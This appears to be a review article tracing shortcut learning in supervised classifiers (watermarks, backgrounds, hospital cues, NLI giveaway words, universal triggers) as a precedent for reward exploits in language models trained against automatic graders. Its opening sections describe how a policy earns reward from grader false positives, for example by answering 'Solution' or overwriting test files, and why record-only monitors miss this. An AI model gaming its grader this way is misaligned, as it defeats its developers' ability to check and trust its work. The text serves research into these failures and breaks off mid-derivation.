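# Shortcut learning in supervised deep learning as a precedent for universal reward exploits

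## What shortcuts and universal reward exploits are

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a trained model does well on its data by using an accidental regularity instead of doing the task its designers meant. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that read chest X-rays less well at a hospital outside its training data, probably because it had partly learned to recognise the hospital, which a metal token in the corner of the film can help identify. Reward exploits, which most papers call reward hacking, are a similar fault in language models trained on scores that an automatic grader gives their responses. In one training run reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model ended up answering questions with bare phrases such as "Solution" because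 the grader, another language model, accepted them as correct.

Some researchers treat reward exploits as a form of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many of the classifier cases under that name and already included reward hacking. How similar the two are depends on how each kind of training works.

### Supervised training, and the test that misses a shortcut

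In supervised training, developers start with a fixed set of labelled examples, such as chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model takes in an image and outputs a probability for each label. A loss function scores that output, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label, so the loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters in small steps that reduce the average loss. Because the loss depends only on the output and the label, a model that bases its answer on the patient's lungs has the same loss as one that gets the same probabilities from a mark in the corner of the image.

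A model can simply memorise its training examples, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. They normally split one collection at random, which gives a same-source test set, one that is "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.) with the training set. This test catches memorising but cannot catch a shortcut. If an accidental cue goes with the label throughout the collection, a rule that uses the cue and a rule that does the task give the same output on every test image, so they get the same score however many images developers hold back. If the cue goes with the label 95 times in 100, a rule that uses only the cue scores about 95%, the same as a model that does the real task and gets one case in twenty wrong.

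In a toy example of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in those pictures favours the shape rule over the other two, so the preference for shape comes from people.

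Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on a same-source test set but fails on data from elsewhere, where the cue is missing or points the wrong way. Tests on such data are called out-of-distribution tests. The accidental regularity that makes the rule work is called an artifact. Overfitting is different, because an overfitted model also fails the same-source test. Zech and colleagues argue that overfitting does not explain why their networks lost accuracy on images from elsewhere, because they stopped training when the score on held-back images stopped improving.

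The idea is older than machine learning. Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. Three years later, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the performance by varying the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinders blocked his view. Questioners who knew the answer unconsciously tensed as the taps approached it and relaxed at the last one, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. In effect, the commission had run a same-source test, presumably with the cue still in view, and Pfungst had run an out-of-distribution test.

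### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Reinforcement learning replaces the labelled responses with a grader. A language model reads a prompt, x, and assigns a probability to every possible response, y. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y|x); the model before reinforcement learning is the base model. The grader takes the prompt and the response and returns a reward r(x,y), here 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it does not. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this method, and many papers call the grader a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, sorts graders by what they compare a response with. Some match the final answer against an answer key, some run the response as code against a set of tests, and others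 are language models that judge the response.

In a training step, the system samples several responses to a prompt from the policy. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty graders on arithmetic problems, used four responses per problem. The grader scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score. If one of four responses passes, the average is 0.25, so that response gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. The optimiser then raises the probability of responses with positive values and lowers that of the rest. If all four pass or all four fail, every value is zero and the prompt has no effect in that step.

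The baseline in this method is therefore the policy's own recent output, not a right answer. The pass rate, V, is the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that the grader accepts. In a large group, an accepted response scores about 1 − V relative to this baseline, and a rejected one about −V. A wrong response that the grader accepts is therefore reinforced most strongly on prompts where the policy mostly fails.

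At the next step the system samples again from the updated policy. Because this sampling is on-policy, there is no fixed dataset of responses, and those used at the thousandth step may be ones that the base model would almost never have produced. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a loop can form. As wrong-but-accepted responses become a larger share of what passes, they also become a larger share of what the optimiser reinforces. Moya and colleagues do not claim that the loop must escalate, since the other influences on the policy change as it trains.

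### Wrong responses that pass

Describing what goes wrong when a policy settles on a bare phrase requires a second function besides the reward. Correctness, c(x,y), is 1 if the response does what the task asks and 0 if it does not. A false positive is a prompt and a response with r(x,y) = 1 and c(x,y) = 0. Graders also reject correct responses, but these errors never reward a wrong one, and Moya and colleagues assume they don't occur to simplify the analysis.

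The training system cannot look up c. If it could, it would use c as the grader. The designers also partly choose what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designers care about valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through bad steps is also a false positive.

RLVR maximises the average reward, which is the probability that the grader accepts a response from the policy. This probability is the same whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. Moya and colleagues prove the stronger result that the complete record of a training run, including every prompt, response, reward and gradient, has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted responses are right or some are wrong. So no monitor that works from the record alone can detect the false positives. This is the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to the same-source test that misses a shortcut.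 The proof assumes the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts, so it doesn't cover a person who reads the transcripts and finds "Solution" on every line.

A policy can exploit only some of a grader's false positives. Egashira and colleagues separate random errors from systematic ones. A grader with random errors flips its verdict with a fixed probability regardless of the response, so the policy cannot make the flips more frequent. A systematic error depends on the prompt and the response. For example, the grader might accept any response that contains a certain word. The policy can learn to write that word, which raises the false-positive rate during training. Such a systematic error is an artifact in the grader, and a reward exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through false positives instead of by doing the task.

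Exploits differ in how many prompts they work on. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) defines the universality of a wrong response as u = m/N, where N is the number of prompts and m is the number on which the grader accepts that response. A response with u = 1 is a universal exploit, and in practice the term also covers responses that pass on nearly every prompt. A wrong response that passes on only one prompt, with u = 1/N, is an instance-specific exploit.

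Universality is different from the grader's error rate. Li and colleagues work with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and 100 possible two-digit answers. Suppose a grader accepts exactly one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem. It might accept "00" on all 64, or a different wrong answer on each. An audit that counted errors per prompt would rate these two graders equal, but they would affect training very differently. One set of parameters produces the answers to all 64 problems, so a change that makes "00" more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on the others, which the first grader would also accept.

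Zhao and colleagues report the share of questions on which a judge accepts a given bare phrase. They call this a false-positive rate, but it is also the phrase's universality, because the response is the same for every question. The definition covers actions too. A policy that overwrites the test file may write different text on each prompt and still be using one exploit.

### Where the artifact lies

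In a classifier, the artifact is a feature of the input that predicts the label, and it is present in the training images from the first step, whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, the artifact is a false positive in the grader, and it has no effect on training until the policy produces a response that triggers it.

A less obvious difference is whether the answers are correct. A shortcut has low loss because it gives mostly right answers on the training data, whereas a reward exploit gives wrong answers on the training prompts and gets high reward because the grader is mistaken. Different checks therefore expose them. Finding a shortcut requires changing the inputs, since accurate labels on data from the same source don't help. Finding an exploit requires changing the grader, but the prompts can stay the same. Someone who carefully checks a handful of accepted responses will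 usually find the exploit, provided it is common by then. Clever Hans has features of both. His cue came from the person judging the answer, and he had to keep tapping until it appeared, much as a policy has to act. But his answers were right, so by these definitions he had a shortcut, not an exploit.

Universality has no good counterpart in classification either. A universal exploit works regardless of the prompt, but a network that has learned to recognise hospitals still depends on the image. The equivalent for a classifier would be to give the same output every time, and because labels vary between examples, this scores no better than the share of the most common label. It could do better only if the dataset counted the same label as right for every example. A grader that accepts "Solution" on most questions is close to such a dataset.

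When the grader is itself a trained model, it can learn shortcuts in the literal sense, before the policy is trained against it. Developers often train a reward model by ordinary supervised learning on pairs of responses, labelled with the one people preferred. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how, if the preferred responses tend to be longer or to agree with the user, the reward model can fit the data by scoring length or agreement. It then ranks responses badly when those features do not go with quality. A policy trained against that reward model is rewarded for length and agreement, so it exploits the grader's own shortcut. *DynaCF* (2026) adds that optimising a policy against such a model can amplify the bias.

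This also helps explain how a grader can do well in its developers' tests and badly in training. The developers test it on a fixed set of responses, but the policy soon produces other kinds, so training tests the grader out of distribution. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses at first and only 17% once the model writing them had become stronger. They caution that nobody has yet directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed responses understate the problem.

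The bare-phrase case fits this account less well. The grader was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model instructed to compare the response with a reference answer, not a model trained specially on labelled verdicts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges accept foreign words for "solution" because the words look harmless and appear often in question-and-answer data. If they are right, this is a shortcut only in a loose sense, because the judge learned it from a very large body of text rather than from a single labelled dataset. The term "shortcut" does not apply at all to a grader that matches strings or runs tests. Such a program has learned nothing, and its false positives come from gaps in rules that somebody wrote.

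## 2016 to 2020: classifiers that relied on watermarks, backgrounds, hospital tags and giveaway words

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers described many classifiers whose test scores depended partly on unintended cues. The strength of the evidence varies a lot. Some researchers planted the cue, or edited it in and out of the input, so they could be fairly sure what the classifier was using. Others measured only a loss of accuracy on new data, which can have several causes.

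### Snow, copyright tags and image borders

The best-known example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. On a photograph, LIME covers up different segments, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model that gives each segment a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether such explanations help people notice the flaw. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the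 animal's colour or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment tested people's judgement and did not measure how often classifiers learn to rely on such cues from ordinary data.

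*LIMEtree* (2020) casts doubt on the snow explanation. LIME's results depend on the colour used to cover each segment, and if that colour is the segment's own average, a covered patch of snow still looks like snow. This criticism of the method is fair, but LIME isn't the only evidence that the wolf classifier relied on snow, since its answers on the 60 extra photographs also varied with the presence of snow. The model examined in *LIMEtree* also gave labels such as "chihuahua", so it cannot have been the two-label wolf classifier.

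Ribeiro and colleagues also reported a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, an old collection of online discussions. It scored 94.0% on held-back posts, but the posts contain headers and author names that correlate with the topic only in this collection. On 819 web pages about each topic, the classifier scored 57.3%, not far above guessing. A second version, trained after people had removed many of these features, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by their scores on held-back posts would have favored the worse classifier.

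The horse photographs, also a natural case, come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this benchmark. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The other was a Fisher-vector model, an older and shallower design that describes small patches of the image numerically, summarises the patches in each of eight areas of the picture, and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45% for the Fisher-vector model and 81.60% for the deep network.

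To see what each model used, they applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output score and divides it among the pixels to form a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher-vector model's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which no one had noticed when the benchmark was set up.

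Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector model called it a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because the two versions of each picture differ only in the tag.

The classifier that relied on the tag was the Fisher-vector model, so accounts that present the case as a failure of deep learning are mistaken. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network did better partly because it had already learned useful features from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. The comparison is imperfect because the Fisher-vector model was trained on the 2007 edition of the benchmark and the deep network on the 2012 edition, so the network may have encountered the tag less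 often.

The deep network had a shortcut of its own. It accepts only square images, so the researchers padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to treat the strip as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the way of padding had a strong effect on its output. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing. It turned up only when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically, with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. The same method sorted the Fisher-vector model's horse predictions into four groups: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. A single classifier can therefore use the intended features on some inputs and a shortcut on others. (The paper also describes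 a game-playing agent that ran up its pinball score by nudging the table.)

The Fisher-vector model relied on backgrounds as well. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the image, and when the researchers gave it an image of a shipwreck on dry land, it classified the ship as an aeroplane.

### New places: camera traps and hospitals

The usual illustration of background shortcuts is a picture of a cow on a beach. It comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports how a commercial image recognition service labelled three photographs. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow". For cows by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and the paper's main evidence is a much larger experiment with camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras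 that biologists leave in the wild. A trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot.

Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, taken by 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained on images from ten locations, then tested on images taken at those locations on different days and on images from nine other locations. All the traps were in one region, so the kinds of animal were the same. On full images, the error was 19.06% at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%.

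Cropping, which removes most of the background, halved the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points, so the background probably explains part of the loss. But the error still more than doubled at new places, and the camera type, lighting and angle also change from one trap to the next. Each trap also had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised the location could guess the animal somewhat better than chance. The horse researchers edited the tags, but Beery and colleagues did not edit the backgrounds, so their experiment clearly shows that the classifiers did badly in new places, but the cause is less certain. Researchers still use the data to test classifiers in new places. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines it with images from the Serengeti to test wildlife recognition across continents.

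The hospital study provided stronger evidence because the researchers manipulated the training data. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the X-ray study described earlier, used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

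They scored their networks by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table gives the AUC on new images from the training hospitals and on images from Indiana, which were not used to train any of the pneumonia networks.

| Training images | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
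|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH only | – | 1.2% | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 34.2% | – | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 34.2% | 1.2% | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, rates set by the researchers | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Both, rates set by the researchers | 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Both, rates set by the researchers | 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, rates set by the researchers | 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
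| Both, rates set by the researchers | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined images, much higher than the other two networks. On the Mount Sinai images alone it scored 0.805 and on the NIH images alone 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The improvement came from ranking patients across hospitals. Most of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai, so a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets 0.861.

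In the last five rows, Zech and colleagues chose 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, changing only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the network to use the hospital as a cue.

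Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it got 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images right. This frequently quoted result is weaker evidence that the pneumonia network used a shortcut, because it shows only that the images contain the information. It does suggest that the cue would be hard to remove. The metal token in the corner was a strong sign of the hospital, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence, so covering the token would not have helped much.

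The same problem can occur inside one hospital. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays every time, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at the images.

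The Indiana scores are rough estimates because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the single-hospital networks did not score significantly worse there than on images from their own hospitals. The labels also differed between hospitals, since at Mount Sinai a report that mentioned pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive. Neither problem explains the pattern in the last five rows, because all five use the same Indiana images.

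### Labelling a pair of sentences from one of them

Text classifiers have similar problems. The most studied case is natural language inference (NLI), where the model decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). The main dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 550,000 pairs. To make it, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each, one per label. MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, used the same method on more varied text, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

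The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always chooses the most common label. A model given only part of the input to test this is called a partial-input baseline. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and word pairs. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have got 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

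Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The gain was largest on SNLI, where the network reached 69.0% accuracy, and smaller or zero on datasets where people had not been asked to write the hypotheses. The cue seems to come largely from how people write when asked for a contradiction.

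Both papers list the words that give the label away. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, and 88% of those were contradictions, because the easiest way to contradict a caption about someone doing something is to write that the person is asleep. "Cat" is also associated with contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues attribute to the many dogs in the photographs. Words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "instrument" go with entailment, because workers replaced a specific word like "guitar" with a general one. Neutral hypotheses often add a reason or a detail that the caption leaves out, so "because" and "tall" are associated with the neutral label. Neutral hypotheses are also longer, with a median of 9 words, whereas 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer.

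Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The example workers saw had the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailment "There are animals outdoors", and a neutral hypothesis in which puppies were running "to catch a stick". Workers who copied the pattern would have repeatedly written "animals", "outdoors" and clauses of purpose.

The 67% comes from many small cues, each of which works on a small share of the pairs. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most predictive words are rare, and that the workers had many different habits. Similarly, the horse tag appeared in only a fifth of the horse pictures. None of these cues covers nearly as many cases as a universal exploit would.

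To test whether models that saw both sentences relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. Three strong models did much worse on the hard pairs. The best of them on SNLI scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's main test set, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts.

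The split supports a weaker claim, that the full test score overstates how well the models do once the hypothesis no longer gives the answer away. A model that used only the hypothesis cues would have got nearly all the hard pairs wrong, because the cues mislead on those pairs. A score of 72.7% therefore means that the model got much of its accuracy from the premise, or from cues that the simple classifier could not use. The hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

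Some of the cues that a hypothesis-only model uses are plainly accidents of how a dataset was made, but others are not clearly artifacts. On one dataset, the model's predictions followed grammar, because the makers had created many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping words automatically, which often produced bad English such as "That is the way the system creations". On another, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for any model. Many hypotheses there were claims that something in the sentence was sentient, and the model had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues call this a different category of bias. The learned association is true of the world, even though the model makes its predictions without the premise.

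### What a partial-input baseline can miss

Researchers still use partial-input baselines. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one with a more modern language model. These baselines are easy to over-interpret in two opposite directions.

When the baseline does well, the part of the input it sees contains a cue, but a model with the full input may not use that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) states this as the accepted interpretation. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes earlier work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who asked whether NLI models ignore the premise and proposed checking with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the same example. The edited horse pictures were one such test.

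*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019) showed that a baseline can fail on a dataset with a trivial pattern if the pattern is visible only in the full input. In one of its groups of SNLI examples, the hypotheses all describe a child crying. The label is contradiction when the premise contains the word "camera" and entailment otherwise. A hypothesis-only model can't tell these cases apart, but a model with both sentences can learn that "camera" plus "crying" means contradiction, without working out whether the child in the premise is smiling. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, makes the same point and adds that a successful baseline doesn't reveal what the cue is.

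Dataset makers who throw out the pairs that a hypothesis-only model can solve may wrongly believe that the remaining pairs are clean. Gururangan and colleagues had already noticed a related problem with this kind of filtering. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

### HANS: a test set where the cue gives the wrong answer

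One cue that needs both sentences is the overlap between them. If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label in MultiNLI is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using this overlap instead of the meaning, and they described three versions of the rule:

| Rule | The model assumes that the premise entails | Example where the rule gives the wrong answer | Training pairs for and against |
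|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

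The last column gives the number of pairs in the MultiNLI training set, and the overlap counts include those in the rows below. A model that follows the overlap rule is right on about 89% of the pairs where the rule applies. It may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a second shallow rule about negation could handle those.

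McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which the rules are wrong half the time. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. To rule out some other explanations for a bad score, they chose nouns that could all plausibly go with all the verbs, so a model could not guess from how likely an event sounds. Any verb that mattered for the grammar also appeared at least 50 times in the training set in the relevant constructions.

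They trained four models on MultiNLI. One ignored word order, one read the words in sequence, one used parse trees, and the last was BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four did well on the normal MultiNLI test. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the rule gave the right answer, but they mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

A score this far below chance is more informative than a drop to 50%, since confusion alone would not produce it. The models answered "entailment" almost every time, as the rules predict. BERT did best overall, but it scored only 39% on examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". BERT could probably tell a subject from an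 object, because another study had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well. McCoy and colleagues think much of the fault lies in the training set, which did too little to make the model use what it could represent.

HANS tests text classifiers much as Pfungst's blinders tested Clever Hans, and both can detect only a cue that the tester already suspects. The three rules HANS tests for came from the researchers' guesses, so a model could pass it while relying on a cue nobody has thought of.

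### Strings that change the answer on almost any input

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports the supervised result closest to a universal exploit. It describes a search for short strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. On SNLI pairs whose right answer was entailment, such triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a trigger made a model answer "to kill american people" to 72% of the questions that began with "why". Another led GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write racist text even after prompts unrelated to race.

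The SNLI figure comes close to measuring how universal a trigger is. With a trigger attached, the classifier was wrong on more than 99% of the entailment pairs, regardless of their subject. If a grader had this flaw, a policy could collect the reward nearly every time by adding the trigger to every response, without doing the task.

The triggers also fit the evidence on giveaway words. Wallace and colleagues report that the triggers confirm that SNLI models exploit biases in the dataset. They optimised the strings against the internals of one model, and the same strings also worked on other models, as one would expect if much of the weakness came from the shared training data. A cue that appears in only a few per cent of the training pairs can have a much wider effect. The word "nobody" appeared in a small share of training hypotheses, but a classifier that gives such a word a lot of weight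 will respond to it in any sentence, including ones where no crowd worker would have put it.

The important difference is that the researchers did the searching. They ran a separate optimisation after training, with full access to the model, whereas ordinary supervised training does not try out new strings. The classifier already had the weakness, but it did not affect the test score until someone searched for it.

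### Which correlations count as artifacts

The artifacts described so far are obviously irrelevant cues, such as copyright tags. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) apply a much stricter standard, arguing that every simple correlation between a feature and the label in a complex language task is spurious. On their view, a single word should carry no information about the answer, because the answer depends on how the words combine. In a balanced dataset with three labels, "sleeping", "animal" and "the" should each appear with every label a third of the time.

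This gives a simple statistical test for artifacts. If "sleeping" had no connection with the label, about 36 of its 108 appearances in Poliak and colleagues' count would be contradictions, give or take 5. The actual count is about 95. With enough data, the test can also detect much milder biases. If a word goes with one label 40% of the time instead of 33%, then 50 appearances would include 20 such cases instead of the expected 17, which could easily be chance. In 5,000 appearances, there would be 2,000 instead of 1,667, a gap of ten standard deviations. Gardner and colleagues show that realistic datasets, written by people with habits, depart further from the ideal as they grow. They also found that models are affected by biases less extreme than those in earlier studies.

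If they are right, searching for datasets without artifacts is futile, and finding another giveaway word adds little. The important questions are how strong the correlation is and how much a model depends on it.

It is debatable whether all of these cues are shortcuts, though. A dog really is an animal, and Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing the easy pairs could stop a model from learning such facts. Similarly, the link between the word "campaign" and the label is spurious by the strict standard, yet a person who saw only the hypothesis would make the same guess as the model, because campaigns are not sentient. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the designers wanted to test reading or knowledge, which cannot be determined from the data.

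### The taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues

The definition of a shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues gave in 2020 is one part of a taxonomy, which sorts decision rules by the tests that they pass:

| Decision rule | Training data | Same-source test | Data from elsewhere | Example for stars and moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" if there is any white pixel |
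| Overfitting solution | passes | fails | fails | match the picture to a memorised one |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails | use the location, or count the white pixels |
| Intended solution | passes | passes | passes | use the shape |

The newsgroup classifier fits the third row because it scored 94.0% on held-back posts and 57.3% on web pages. Most of the others are harder to place. The X-ray network trained on both hospitals dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but that is still well above guessing and higher than either single-hospital network scored there. The NLI models got most of the hard pairs right. These models seem to have combined the intended features with a shortcut, and the taxonomy sorts whole rules, so it has no row for a mixture.

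Testing a network on X-rays from another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. Zech and colleagues mention a possible example for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network might learn to look for the drain. Drains probably appear on X-rays in every hospital, so the network would pass the test but still be of little use for untreated patients, who matter most. To catch the shortcut, someone would have to think of testing on X-rays without drains.

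Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts both to opportunities in the data, such as grass behind most of the cows, and to the way a model combines the available features into a rule. They argue that collecting more data does not remove the opportunities, because large datasets have systematic biases too. In one of their examples of the second source, a standard network labels a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant", because it relies on texture and largely ignores shape. The design of the model affects which rules it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the picture, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, all four models learned from the same MultiNLI pairs, but the one that used parse trees was the best at rejecting a false subsequence such as "The actor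 danced".

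## 2018 to 2023: why training prefers shortcuts

Gradient descent, the training procedure, affects which rule a model learns, as do the data and the model's design. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups studied how gradient descent leads to shortcuts. Most used artificial tasks, because nobody knows exactly how reliable each cue in a real photograph is or how hard it is for a network to use.

### One step of logistic regression

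A task with only two features is enough to produce a shortcut. In one such task, the labels are +1 and −1, and the true feature always equals the label. The artifact is either +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label's in 95% of the examples in each class. A classifier that used only the true feature would never make a mistake.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss on an example with label y is log(1 + e^(−ys)). At each step, gradient descent moves a feature's weight by the learning rate η times the average, over all examples, of

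y · x · (1 − q)

where x is the feature's value and q is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the right label. Both weights start at zero, so at first q is one half for every example.

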